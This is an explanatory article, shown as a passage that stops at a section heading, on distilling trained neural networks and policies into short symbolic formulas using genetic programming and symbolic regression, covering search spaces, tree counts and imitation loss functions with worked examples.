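# Recovering formulas that imitate a trained neural network by genetic programming and symbolic regression

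## What it means to replace a trained network by a formula

A trained neural network is a mathematical function. It multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple curve, and repeats this over several layers to produce its output numbers. Anyone with the weights could write the whole calculation as a single formula, but it would be too long to read. *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (Hein, Udluft and Runkler, 2017) reports that the formula for a tiny network with two hidden layers of ten units each would have a size of 1,581, on a scale where a variable, a constant or a plus sign counts 1 and the most complex function counts 5. Replacing a network by a formula therefore means finding a short formula whose outputs are close enough to the network's for the intended use.

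The trained network is called the teacher, and the formula that replaces it is called the student expression. The teacher may also be one part of a larger network. To find a student, researchers record the teacher's outputs for a set of inputs, and a program searches for an expression that gives nearly the same outputs. They do not need to examine the teacher's weights. This search is called symbolic regression because it fits the form of the formula as well as its constants, whereas ordinary regression assumes a form, such as a straight line, and fits only the constants. The most common method is genetic programming, which keeps a population of candidate expressions and improves it by selection and random variation.

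### A formula for an artificial grazer

Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (2026), in *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation*, give a small example. They simulate agents that live on a grid, eat grass, age, reproduce and die. At each time step an agent observes eleven numbers between 0 and 1: the grass underfoot and in each of four directions, the presence of other agents in each of those directions, its own energy and its age. It then moves left, up, right or down, or stays where it is. An agent's policy, the rule that maps its observations to actions, is a network with 300 weights. Offspring inherit their parent's weights with random changes, and agents that find too little grass starve.

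For one agent, which had lived 434 time steps, Wang and colleagues recorded the network's action on 512 random observations. The formula they obtained was

$$\operatorname{argmax}(\text{grass left},\ \text{grass up},\ \text{grass right},\ \text{age})$$

The function argmax returns the position of the largest number in its list. Each position stands for an action, where 1 is left, 2 is up, 3 is right, 4 is down and 5 is stay. Suppose the grass readings are 0.2 to the left, 0.7 above and 0.4 to the right, and the agent's age is 0.3. The second number is the largest, so the agent goes up. If its age were 0.8 instead, the fourth number would be the largest and the agent would go down. The agent therefore goes left, up or right, wherever there is most grass, until its age exceeds all three readings, and then it goes down.

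The fourth entry in the list means "down", but its value is the agent's age and does not depend on the grass below. An old agent following this formula therefore goes down whether or not anything grows there. The list has no fifth entry, so the formula never yields "stay", and seven of the eleven inputs have no effect on it.

The formula and the network agree on 509 of the 512 observations, an accuracy of 99.4%. In the other three, the network went right, while the formula gives left twice and up once. The agent's most common action made up only 27% of its actions on random observations, so the high accuracy doesn't come from a network that nearly always does the same thing. The 27% is close to what the formula would suggest, since four numbers drawn independently from the same range would each be the largest a quarter of the time.

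Wang and colleagues got this formula in a preliminary experiment from a transformer, a type of neural network, that they had already trained to write formulas. It did not come from the genetic search they ran as a rival method, though they report that the search tends to produce formulas of similar length. The 512 observations were random numbers, and many may never arise on the grid. Measuring how well the formula matches the agent in situations it does meet would require roll-outs, which are recorded runs of a policy in its environment with the observation and action at each step.

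A search program stores such a formula as an expression tree. The inner nodes hold the operators, which are functions such as addition, sine or argmax, and the leaves hold the operands, which are input variables and constants. The grazer's formula has argmax at the root and four leaves below it. Complexity is by default the number of nodes, so this formula has a complexity of 5.

### The task, and the search in outline

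Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, a paper on a software package that fits formulas to parts of networks, write symbolic regression as a minimisation. With $T$ for the teacher, $x_1,\dots,x_N$ for the inputs and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of permitted expressions, the task is to find

$$s^{*}=\arg\min_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(T(x_i),\,s(x_i)\big)$$

The function $\ell$ measures how far the student's output is from the teacher's on one input, and the sum is the imitation loss. If $\ell$ is 1 when two actions differ and 0 when they agree, the loss is the number of mistakes, which is 3 for the grazer's formula. Wang and colleagues state the same task as a search for the highest accuracy. Most searches add a penalty for complexity, so that an expression of fifty nodes does not beat one of five nodes when its loss is only slightly lower. The program compares candidates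 by the resulting number, called their fitness.

The definition lets the person who runs the search choose the inputs and $\mathcal{S}$. It doesn't include the network's weights, so two networks that give the same outputs on the chosen inputs count as the same teacher, even if they compute them differently. The best expression is only the best within $\mathcal{S}$. If Wang and colleagues had left argmax and argmin out of their operators, the search would have found a longer nest of comparisons for the grazer's policy, if it found the policy at all.

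Trying every expression is hopeless for all but the smallest sets, because their number explodes as variables and operators are added. Nor can one slide smoothly downhill, as in the training of a network, since between a plus sign and a sine there is nothing in the middle. Genetic programming makes do with guesses and corrections. Sharan, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Distillation for Learned TCP Congestion Control*, applied it to a network that decides how fast a computer should send data over a shared link, given recent measurements of delay and of how much of what it sent got through. Their procedure contains the whole loop:

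1. Record the teacher. They run the trained network in a simulator, with the randomness in its choice of actions switched off, and store every observation together with the action. They do this once and use the same store for the rest of the search.
2. Draw random expressions. The program puts together operators and operands at random from the permitted lists.
3. Score them. It evaluates each expression on the stored observations and compares the results with the teacher's actions.
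4. Vary and prune. The program changes parts of the expressions at random and cuts parts away, with the loss as its guide, and then scores the new candidates as before. Many versions also swap pieces between two expressions.
5. Accept or restart. The best candidates go forward if they reach a set threshold. If the search fails to converge, or converges on something too poor, the program throws everything away and starts again from new random expressions.

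A run is one genetic search, from a fresh random population to its stopping point. During the scoring in step 3, the program only computes what each candidate expression would have done in situations that the teacher brought about, so no candidate controls the link.

### Why anyone wants the formula

Hein and colleagues had industrial plant in mind, such as wind and gas turbines, and their reason was acceptance: engineers are readier to deploy a controller that they can understand. One of their test problems shows how far this can go. A car too weak to climb a hill directly has to rock back and forth to gain momentum. The shortest policy that genetic programming found for it consists of a single variable, the car's velocity: push in whichever direction the car is already moving. It gets the car to the top, although longer formulas get it there in fewer steps. (They found this policy by scoring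 candidates on simulated reward and not by imitation, but it is as good an illustration of a readable policy as one could ask for.)

Some people want to verify a policy rather than read it. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained a network to drive a simulated racing car, searched for a short program that drove like it, and then proved several properties of the program with standard software verification tools. These proofs apply only to the program, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to use the program instead of the network to drive the car.

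Speed matters most in congestion control, the problem Sharan and colleagues study. It runs inside the operating system, with little memory and computing power to spare, and may have to make a new decision every time a signal travels to the other end and back. They report that their distilled rules run orders of magnitude faster than the teacher networks. The speedup is much smaller when formulas replace only parts of a large network. Tan and colleagues substituted formulas for one to seven of the 28 feed-forward blocks in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the model ran 2 to 19% faster but predicted text somewhat less well.

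Researchers also hope that the formula will perform better than the network on unfamiliar inputs. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) gives this as one reason to prefer programmatic policies. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) found that the formulas they extracted from networks trained on physical simulations did perform better on such inputs. Wang and colleagues put formulas to a more unusual use: their agents can pass them to one another even when their networks have different architectures and so cannot exchange weights.

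### How fitting a teacher differs from fitting data

Symbolic regression usually starts from measurements. Koza (1994), in *Genetic programming as a means for programming computers by natural selection*, used it to recover an economic equation from noisy empirical data. Each target value in such data combines a regularity with some error, so an expression that passes through every point also fits the error.

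A deterministic teacher network always gives the same output for the same input, so its targets carry no measurement noise. Any remaining loss reflects a real difference between the network and the formula. If the permitted operators include those inside the network, the network written out in full is an expression with exactly zero loss. Short expressions are therefore preferred here less to avoid fitting noise than to make the result readable, although a long expression can still overfit a small sample of inputs. Targets do become noisy if the teacher picks its actions partly at random, as many trained policies do, which is why Sharan and colleagues switched the randomness off.

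The other large difference is that running the teacher on new inputs produces more targets, with no need for new measurements. Makinen, Bartlett and colleagues (2026), in *The Degeneracy Distillery*, trained networks to re-express the parameters of a scientific model in more convenient coordinates, then searched for formulas for those coordinates. On one test problem they had about 250 points left over from an earlier stage. They drew about 2,000 new ones, ran them through the networks and gave the results to the search. Across their experiments, this was the most consistent way to improve the search's convergence.

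A trained network can label any number of new points, but the labels reflect only what the network has learned. Tan and colleagues trained networks on just ten data points from physical systems such as a cooling rod, used them to produce more points, and recovered the exact solutions. This worked because they had included the governing equation in the networks' training, so the extra points carried information that the equation already implied. If a network is trained without such an equation, a formula that imitates it will reproduce its mistakes as closely as its correct outputs, and the imitation loss does not measure the difference.

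A trained network can also be run on new inputs chosen during the search, whereas a fixed table of measurements can't provide outputs for them. Verma and colleagues point out that an unfinished program imitating the network may steer the car into a wall, where the network would never have gone. Recordings of the network's own driving contain no such situation, so they don't show how to correct the program there. Verma and colleagues therefore run the current program from time to time, add the situations it gets into to the list of inputs, and use the network's actions in those situations as new targets. Their search is not genetic (it lists program templates and tunes the numbers in them), but the procedure doesn't depend on the type of search.

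Finally, one can fit a formula to each component of a network separately. Suppose, as Cranmer and colleagues do, that the true relation combines two unknown functions, and that a search would have to consider a billion expressions for each. A search on raw data has to find both functions at once, so it must consider $10^{18}$ combinations. If a network has learned each function in a separate component, the search can fit the components one at a time and has only two billion expressions to consider. Tan and colleagues report that a search on raw data from simulated particles failed to find the forces between them, while a search on the relevant component of a trained network succeeded. This approach requires a network designed so that its components correspond to the parts of the problem.

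For a policy, one can also ignore the trained network and score each formula by the reward it earns. Verma and colleagues chose imitation because reward adds up over a long time and can jump irregularly as the program changes, whereas distance from the network is simpler to reduce. Hein and colleagues tried both approaches and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, since imitation worked for them only on small, simple problems.

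### Origins

Genetic programming grew out of the genetic algorithm, which John Holland described in 1975 and which bred fixed-length strings of characters. John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford University, bred trees of functions and inputs instead, so that the size and shape of a solution could vary. A Stanford report he wrote in 1990 already lists symbolic regression among the applications. Training a simple model on a network's predictions was a separate tradition. The review *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) distinguishes "pedagogical" methods, which treat the network as a whole, from "decompositional" ones, which fit its individual units. The survey *Evolutionary approaches to explainable machine learning* (2023) describes how Evans and colleagues combined the two traditions, using genetic programming to build small decision trees that reproduce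 the predictions of any classifier.

In 2017, Hein and colleagues imitated trained neural policies in this way as a baseline for their own reward-based method. Cranmer, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks*, applied the idea to values computed inside a network. They trained a graph network, which computes a "message" for each pair of bodies and adds the messages up, to predict the motion of simulated bodies under an attraction that falls off as $1/r$. They then recorded the messages in 1,000 new simulations and gave them to Eureqa, a commercial program for symbolic regression. For one component of the message, Eureqa returned $(0.46\,m_2\Delta y-1.55\,m_2\Delta x)/r^2$, where $m_2$ is the mass of the other body and $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the distances to it along the two axes. This is a weighted sum of the two components of the true force.

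## The space of candidate expressions

Eureqa could return that weighted sum only because its operators included addition, multiplication and division, and its operands included the masses and distances. The choice of operators, operands and size limit defines the set of permitted expressions.

When the set of candidate expressions is small, one can try them all and see exactly what the choice of operators and size limit rules out. Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues (2024), in *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, did this with measurements of friction in rough pipes. They allowed one input variable and six operators (the four of arithmetic, the reciprocal and a power), listed every distinct expression of up to 10 nodes and fitted the constants in each. The lowest mean squared error was 0.0027, compared with 0.0015 when they allowed 12 nodes. Unless the fitting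 of constants missed something, no search limited to these operators and 10 nodes can beat 0.0027 on these data. Only about one in 10,000 expressions came close to the minimum, and nine in ten were no better than a single constant.

### Arity, grammars and types

An operator's arity is the number of arguments it takes. Addition has arity two, sine has arity one, and the argmax in the grazer's formula took four arguments. In an expression tree, the number of subtrees under each operator node must equal the operator's arity.

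A grammar is a set of replacement rules that generates every permitted expression and no others. Kronberger and colleagues use one rule:

$$E \to x \mid p \mid \mathrm{inv}(E) \mid \mathrm{powabs}(E,E) \mid (E+E) \mid (E-E) \mid E\times E \mid E\div E$$

The bars separate alternatives. The input is $x$, $p$ is a constant that the program fits later, inv is the reciprocal and powabs is a power. A derivation starts with $E$. For example, replacing it with $E\times E$, then the first $E$ with $p$ and the second with $x$, gives $p\times x$.

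One symbol is enough here because every expression in this grammar is a number. If the operators include comparisons, some expressions are Booleans (true or false), and $\sin(x<y)$ makes no sense. A grammar can exclude it by using separate symbols for numbers and Booleans, so that "less than" takes two numbers and gives a Boolean, "and" takes two Booleans, and sine takes only a number. Another solution is to count true as 1 and false as 0. Every operator then accepts every input, and $\sin(x<y)$ is a valid expression that equals either $\sin(0) = 0$ or $\sin(1) \approx 0.84$.

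Requiring operands to have the right type greatly reduces the number of candidate expressions. Suppose the only operators are plus and "less than", and both take numbers as operands. Without type rules, the operators in a tree with five operator nodes can be chosen in $2^5=32$ ways. With type rules, only 2 ways remain, because "less than" returns a Boolean, which neither operator accepts, so it can appear only at the root. *Alpha Discovery via Grammar-Guided Learning and Search* (2026) compares three successively smaller spaces for a larger set of operators: arbitrary strings of symbols, strings that obey a grammar, and strings that also obey rules about meaning.

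### Expressions without a value

A well-formed expression can still be undefined for some inputs. The quotient $x\div y$ has no value where $y$ is 0, and $\log x$ has no real value where $x$ is negative. If a candidate is undefined at even one of thousands of stored observations, the program can't compute its imitation loss.

Many programs therefore use protected operators. Protected division returns a fixed number, often 1, when the denominator is zero or very close to it. Kronberger and colleagues protect the power operator by computing $|a|^b$, because a negative number raised to a fractional power is usually not real. Protection changes what the printed formula means. If protected division returns 1 for denominators below 0.001, then $1\div x$ climbs to 1,000 as $x$ shrinks and then drops to 1. Anyone who copies the formula into a program with ordinary division gets a different policy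 when $x$ is below 0.001.

Discarding the offending expressions avoids this. Cox, Grundler and Li (2026) fitted formulas to a simulator of colliding gold nuclei in *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow*. They rejected any formula with a singularity, a point where its value goes to infinity, within the range of their data. Some of the rejected formulas fitted noticeably better than those they kept.

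### Constants

The simplest way to supply constants is a fixed list. The grammar of Wang and colleagues has eleven, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A threshold of 0.25 is not on the list, so a formula can include it only by combining other constants, which adds nodes.

Classical genetic programming sets each new constant to a random number, and only random variation can change it afterwards. Many newer programs instead put a placeholder in the tree and fit its value numerically. In their genetic search, Kronberger and colleagues improve each candidate's constants with ten steps of BFGS, a standard method that uses the slope of the error.

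A placeholder for constants keeps the set of trees smaller. Adding eleven specific constants to eleven inputs doubles the number of operands, which multiplies the number of trees with five binary operators by $2^6=64$. Adding a single placeholder multiplies it by only 1.7, but scoring each tree then requires optimising its constants. Kronberger and colleagues needed 5 to 10 hours on one processor core to list all unique expressions of up to 12 nodes. Fitting the constants thoroughly to a set of galaxy measurements then took about five days on 320 cores.

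How much good constants matter depends on the output. In *Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Sharan and colleagues (2022) evolved formulas that play video games, with one formula per action. In a stage that scored formulas by game reward, adding gradient descent on the constants raised the reward from 12.2 to 20.2. They suspect this is because two actions often have nearly equal values, so a slightly wrong constant changes which action is chosen. However, gradient descent can't tune a threshold $p$ in a comparison $x<p$, because the result changes only when $p$ passes one of the recorded values of $x$, and the gradient is zero everywhere else.

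### Counting the trees

Suppose all operators are binary, and let there be $b$ of them, with $m$ operands and $n$ operator nodes in the tree. The number of shapes such a tree can have is the Catalan number

$$C_n=\frac{1}{n+1}\binom{2n}{n}$$

which is 1, 2, 5, 14 and 42 for $n$ from 1 to 5. Each of the $n$ operator nodes can hold any of $b$ operators. A binary tree with $n$ operator nodes always has $n+1$ leaves, and each leaf can hold any of $m$ operands. The number of trees is therefore

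$$C_n\times b^{\,n}\times m^{\,n+1}$$

Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, give this formula. For the four operators of arithmetic it yields:

| Operator nodes | All nodes | Trees with 5 operands | Trees with 6 operands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 100 | 144 |
| 2 | 5 | 4,000 | 6,912 |
| 5 | 11 | 672 million | 2.0 billion |
| 10 | 21 | 8.6 × 10^17 | 6.4 × 10^18 |

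A program that scores a million expressions per second would take about 11 minutes to score the 672 million expressions with five operator nodes, and 27,000 years to score those with ten. Adding either a sixth operand or a fifth operator triples the count at five operator nodes. Each further operator node multiplies the count by a factor that approaches $4bm$, which is 80 here. *Vertical Symbolic Regression* (2023) derives an upper bound with the same growth, counting constants as one additional operand.

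Unary operators such as sine add less, because they don't create new leaves. With $u$ of them, the root of a tree holds either a unary operator above one subtree or a binary operator above two, so

$$E_n=u\,E_{n-1}+b\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}E_k\,E_{n-1-k},\qquad E_0=m$$

where $E_n$ is the number of trees with $n$ operator nodes of either kind. Adding sine, exponential and logarithm to the example raises the count at $n=5$ from 672 million to 1.03 billion. (The shortcut recurrence that Lample and Charton print has $p_1$, their symbol for $u$, where $p_1^2$ belongs, so it is right only for zero or one unary operator.)

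These counts give every tree equal weight, but a program that draws trees at random usually favours some over others, so an expression in the set can have very little chance of being drawn. Lample and Charton point out that simple methods, such as deciding at each node with a fixed probability whether to stop, favour deep trees over broad ones.

### Many trees for one function

With five variables as operands, the 100 trees with one operator node represent only 72 different functions. For example, $x+y$ equals $y+x$, and all five expressions of the form $x-x$ are zero. Duplication increases with tree size. Kronberger and colleagues found 80,407 unique expressions among all trees of up to 10 nodes, or about one for every 50 trees. At 12 nodes there were 1,083,803 unique expressions, and the ratio of trees to unique expressions was higher.

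Fitted constants add to the duplication. The expressions $p_1(x+p_2)$ and $p_1x+p_2$ describe the same family of straight lines, although the fitted numbers differ. A constant can be written as $p_1$, $p_1+p_2$ or $p_1/p_2^{p_3}$. In the runs on pipe friction with limits of 10 and 12 nodes, about half of the expressions in the population reduced to a constant, and only 10 to 20% of the expressions visited during a run were unique.

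de Franca and Kronberger (2025), in *Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression*, remove duplicates with an equality graph, a data structure that stores equivalent expressions such as $x+x$ and $2x$ as one group. Their program can then detect that it has already scored a new candidate in another form, as long as its list of algebraic rules covers the equivalence. But duplicates may also help the search. The expression $2x_1+(x_2/x_2-1)$ equals $2x_1$, so the part in parentheses doesn't affect accuracy. If a later change turns one $x_2$ into $x_3$, that part starts to affect the output, and the search reaches a function that was several changes away from $2x_1$. Kronberger and colleagues leave open whether preventing repeats would make genetic programming more efficient.

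### Two spaces in use

The congestion-control rules of Sharan and colleagues come from a system called SymbolicPCC. Its space and the artificial-life grammar of Wang and colleagues are very different:

| | SymbolicPCC | Artificial-life grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Recent values of three network statistics | Eleven observations between 0 and 1 |
| Operators | Arithmetic, powers, roots, trigonometric functions, exponential and logarithm; comparisons and Boolean logic; slope of a history, value at a position in a history | Operators with one to five arguments, including absolute value and argmax |
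| Memory | A flag that carries over to the next decision | None |
| Output | Change in the sending rate | Number of an action, 1 to 5 |
| Size limit | A maximum depth of conditions | 30 tokens |

The statistics in SymbolicPCC describe how fast delay is growing, how delay compares with its lowest value so far, and how many packets go out for each one that arrives. Whether delay is rising or falling is an important clue to congestion, so Sharan and colleagues added an operator that returns the average slope of a history. Without it, a formula would have to compute the slope from individual past values.

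The flag serves a similar purpose. In the policy they recovered, the rules that respond to heavy congestion lower the sending rate and set the flag to 1. While the flag is 1, the policy follows separate recovery rules, and it resets the flag to 0 once the network is stable again. The same observation can therefore lead to different actions, which is impossible for a formula that depends on the observation alone. A longer history would also have supplied this information, but Sharan and colleagues rejected it because the number of possible expressions would become far too large. If the last ten values of each statistic were separate operands, there would be 30 operands instead of three, and the counting formula would give a million times as many trees with five binary operators.

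*Discovering Dynamic Symbolic Policies with Genetic Programming* (de Vries, Keemink and van Gerven, 2024) uses a more general form of memory. It evolved policies for reward rather than imitation, and gave each policy several internal variables. Each variable has its own expression for how it changes over time, and the expression for the action takes these variables as input instead of the observations, so the search has to find several trees at once.

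In the artificial-life grammar, the policy takes whichever of the five action numbers is nearest to the formula's output. All inputs and constants lie between 0 and 1, so a formula such as "grass left plus age" can only select left (up to 1.5) or up (above 1.5). But argmax and argmin return action numbers directly, which helps explain why a formula as short as the grazer's can imitate a network so well.

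### A branch is also an expression

Policies often have the form "if this holds, do $a$, otherwise do $b$". This doesn't require a special kind of node. If $c$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't, the rule is

$$c\times a+(1-c)\times b$$

The result is $a$ when $c=1$, because the second term vanishes, and $b$ when $c=0$. Since $a$ and $b$ can themselves be branches, a single expression can represent a whole decision tree. Sharan and colleagues use this identity to treat their rules, which the program extends condition by condition, as a single formula.

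An arithmetic conditional evaluates both branches, so if $b$ divides by zero, the product $0\times b$ is undefined even when the condition selects $a$. An "if" statement in an ordinary program would compute only $a$.

Branches written this way are also long. Without argmax, the grazer's formula becomes a decision tree with seven comparisons and eight outcomes. In the most direct translation, each comparison adds 11 nodes because the three-node expression $c$ appears twice, so the whole formula has 85 nodes instead of 5. Cleverer arrangements are shorter, but 85 nodes is far beyond the limit of 30 tokens.

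### Missing and surplus operators

Some functions can't be built from the remaining operators. Arithmetic can only approximate a sine, and only over a limited range. For example, $x-x^3/6$ is within 0.01 of $\sin x$ at $x=1$, but at $x=3$ it is −1.5, while $\sin x$ is 0.14. A search without the sine operator may still reach a low loss if the recorded inputs all lie near zero.

Usually nobody knows which operator is missing. Cox and colleagues allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and the second, third and fourth powers. Their formulas reproduced the simulator's outputs well but did badly at the inverse task of predicting the stiffness of nuclear matter from two measurable outputs. At the lowest beam energy, the average $R^2$ was only 0.35 (1 is a perfect fit). Neural networks trained on the same data did consistently better, and some of their surfaces had ripples that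 a sine or cosine might have captured. Cox and colleagues also suggest that two outputs may not contain enough information. But the networks did better with the same two outputs, so part of the shortfall must come from the operators or the search.

Adding more operators enlarges the set of candidate expressions and creates more duplicates. SymbolicPCC, for example, includes sine, cosine, tangent and cotangent, although the first two and division are enough to write the others. A sine with a fitted constant can also overfit. With $p$ large enough, $\sin(px)$ oscillates so fast that it can pass close to almost any handful of values between −1 and 1, so a close fit at those points is no evidence that the formula is accurate between them.

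Nesting limits are a way to keep an operator while forbidding its worst uses. Without them, three fourth powers inside one another give $x^{64}$ in four nodes, which a plain size limit would welcome. Cox and colleagues allow no power inside a fourth power, only a square inside a cube, and one further power inside a square. The highest nested power is then the eighth. They also cap complexity at 20 nodes. One of the formulas they selected is an eighth power, right at the limit:

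$$\left(1.038-\frac{7.047}{K}-\frac{0.0854}{X}\right)^8$$

Here $K$ is the stiffness and $X$ measures how readily particles scatter inside the nuclear matter. The formula fits the simulator with an $R^2$ of 0.9993, but a higher power, which the limit excluded, might have fitted better.

Knowledge of the problem can narrow the set much further. De Vries and colleagues limited the search to basic arithmetic for steering an oscillating mass, because the best controller for it is known from theory to be linear. They also rejected any policy whose action didn't depend on its internal variables, because the search tended to get stuck on these stable policies. Wang and colleagues tried the extreme case, a space with a single formula that always moves the agent towards the most grass. Every network then has the same student expression regardless of what it does, so the space is useless for imitation.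 When agents retrained their own networks on this formula, they seemed to live longer in a small simulated world, but the benefit disappeared in a larger world with the full grammar.

### Images and other large inputs

Even in black and white, a screen of 210 by 160 pixels gives a formula 33,600 possible inputs. With four binary operators, there are 4.5 billion ways to choose and combine two of them. A formula that uses every pixel needs at least 33,599 operator nodes, because each binary operator joins only two subtrees. A short formula with a few pixels wouldn't work either, since no particular pixel gives the position of a ball. Zheng and colleagues say that searches on raw images become intractable because of this small arity. Earlier systems avoided the problem with operators that take a whole image, such as the mean or skewness of its pixels, but people find the resulting formulas hard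 to interpret.

Zheng and colleagues shrink the input first. A neural network that learns without labels detects the objects on the screen, and the program keeps the 16 most probable ones. Each object supplies four numbers, its horizontal and vertical position and velocity, which makes 64 operands. (For similar reasons, Tan and colleagues reduce the layers of a language model before they fit formulas to them.) In a game of table tennis, a short expression can now mean something:

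$$y_{\text{ball}}+v_{y,\text{ball}}\times(x_{\text{racket}}-x_{\text{ball}})\times c$$

This is the height at which the ball will reach the racket, if $c$ converts horizontal distance into time. Zheng and colleagues give this nine-node expression as an example of what a subtree might contain. Even so, with 64 operands, four operators and five operator nodes, there are about $3\times10^{15}$ possible trees, over four million times as many as with five operands.

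The formula's performance also depends on the detector. In one adventure game, the reward was 3,250 with a fully trained detector and 1,091 with one that had received 30% of its training. In a circus game, hiding the relevant objects 90% of the time cut the reward from 7,690 to 900, while hiding an irrelevant object had no effect. Some detector errors were harmless. When the detector split a ring of fire into four pieces, the search found a formula that consistently used the position of one piece. The detector is still a neural network, and the formula replaces only the part of the policy that comes after it.

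## Scoring a candidate against the teacher's actions

A genetic search keeps the expressions with the best scores. Each score depends on both the loss function and the inputs on which the program computes the loss, so changing the inputs can change which expression scores best.

### Recording the teacher

Trained policies usually output probabilities rather than a single action. For discrete choices, the network assigns a probability to each action. For a continuous action such as a torque, it usually outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve from which the agent draws its action. To record deterministic actions, researchers take the most probable action or the mean. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which extracts symbolic rules from controllers for mobile-phone networks, keeps only the mean in the continuous case. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable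 Logic*, turned trained policies into ordered lists of logical rules and used a fixed ranking of actions to break ties consistently.

Removing the randomness changes the policy, and the deterministic version may earn more or less reward than the original. Garrido-Merchán therefore calculates the difference in reward separately from the student's errors.

For congestion control, Sharan and colleagues divide time into short intervals. At the start of each interval, the agent receives recent statistics and sets the sending rate for the whole interval. They record each observation and the action that followed as one row of a table. The program scores every generation on this same table, so scores are comparable across generations. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025), which fits formulas to learned training rules, also keeps its inputs fixed by generating them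 in one large batch.

Such a table covers only the conditions in the simulator. Sharan and colleagues simulated links that carry 100 to 500 packets per second, with delays of 50 to 500 milliseconds and losses of up to 5%, so a candidate's behavior on a faster link does not affect its score.

### Loss functions

For continuous actions the usual loss is the mean squared error:

$$\mathrm{MSE}(s)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(T(x_i)-s(x_i)\big)^2$$

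Squaring makes one error of 2 as costly as four errors of 1, so a search with this loss tolerates many small errors to avoid a large one. The value also depends on the units of the action. Researchers therefore often report

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\big(T(x_i)-s(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i\big(T(x_i)-\bar T\big)^2}$$

where $\bar T$ is the teacher's average output. A perfect copy has an $R^2$ of 1, and a formula that always returns the average has an $R^2$ of 0.

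The teacher may be more reliable on some inputs than on others. Makinen and colleagues use an ensemble of networks, take the average output as the target, and measure how far the members disagree at each input. Their loss is Gaussian, so it divides each squared error by the square of that disagreement. If the members differ by 0.1 at one input and by 0.5 at another, the same error counts 25 times as much at the first.

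When the student has to reproduce action probabilities, the standard loss is the cross-entropy. With $p_a(x)$ for the teacher's probability of action $a$ and $q_a(x)$ for the student's, it is

$$\mathrm{CE}(s)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{a}p_a(x_i)\ln q_a(x_i)$$

If the recorded actions are deterministic, $p$ is 1 for the action the teacher took and 0 for the others, so each row adds $-\ln q$ for that action to the loss. This is 0.11 if the student gave the action a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01.

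Cross-entropy requires positive outputs that add up to 1, and nothing in an expression tree guarantees that. Dutta, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *S-REINFORCE*, fitted formulas to the action probabilities of networks that were still learning. One task was to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. With $\theta$ for the pole's angle and $\omega$ for its angular velocity, they obtained

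$$q_{\text{left}}=0.52-2\theta-0.595\,\omega$$

At $\theta=0.1$ and $\omega=1$ this is −0.275. Dutta and colleagues replace negative probabilities with 0.5, which is odd because a value so far below zero strongly favours pushing right. A more common remedy is the softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of each output and divides each result by their sum.

For discrete choices one can simply count matches:

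$$\mathrm{Acc}(s)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[s(x_i)=T(x_i)\big]$$

The bracket is 1 when the actions agree and 0 when they don't. Wang and colleagues use this measure for their grazing agents. Squared error would be wrong there because the actions are numbered arbitrarily. With left as 1, up as 2 and stay as 5, answering "stay" instead of "left" would add 16 to the error, while answering "up" would add 1. However, counting matches ignores how close a candidate is to correcting its errors. Two candidates with 400 correct actions out of 512 have the same score, even if a slight change to a constant would correct most of one's errors and none of the other's.

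It is unclear which loss produced the congestion-control rules. The main text of the paper by Sharan and colleagues names cross-entropy, while their appendix describes the fitness as "simply the MSE". The appendix is more plausible. The action is a change in sending rate, which the table stores as one number per row, so there are no probabilities to compare. Where the teacher's actions are nearly constant, the procedure also uses their mean, which is the constant with the lowest squared error. The two statements can be reconciled if the formula's output is the mean of a bell curve with a fixed width $\sigma$. In that case

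$$-\ln q\big(T(x)\big)=\frac{\big(T(x)-s(x)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\text{constant}$$

and both losses rank the candidates in the same order.

### From a number to an action

Most expressions return a number, which the program must convert to a discrete action before comparing it with the teacher's. A threshold is enough for two actions. For example, the one-variable policy for the car on the hill pushes according to the sign of the velocity. For more actions, Wang and colleagues round to the nearest action number, which makes the order of the actions matter. A formula that rises smoothly from 1 (left) to 3 (right) must pass through 2 (up), so the agent goes up for a band of inputs in between. An argmax inside the expression avoids this because its result jumps directly from one position to another.

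One can also fit a formula for each action and take the action whose formula gives the largest value. Only the order of the values then matters. If every formula is within 0.1 of the teacher's value, the student picks the teacher's action wherever the teacher's best value exceeds the second best by more than 0.2. Where the margin is smaller, errors of this size can change the action, but squared error on the values doesn't distinguish the two cases.

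An expression tree returns one number, so a policy with several outputs needs several trees. For a two-link pendulum with three possible torques, Dutta and colleagues ran only two searches, because the third torque's probability is 1 minus the other two. A simulated lunar lander needed four trees, for the mean and spread of each of its two engine controls. A task in which the agent builds molecules symbol by symbol needed 45, one for each possible symbol. These 45 formulas came from separate searches and their outputs didn't add up to 1, so Dutta and colleagues rescaled the outputs before each choice.

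*Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* searches for each control's tree separately because searching for all the trees at once would involve too many combinations. Separate searches are possible because the teacher computes a separate distribution for each control, and a later module enforces the constraints that link the controls. The drawback is that the formulas may each be accurate most of the time but all be accurate together much less often. For example, a four-legged robot with three joints per leg needs twelve formulas. If each is close enough 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all twelve are close enough only 54% of the time.

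### Which inputs to score on

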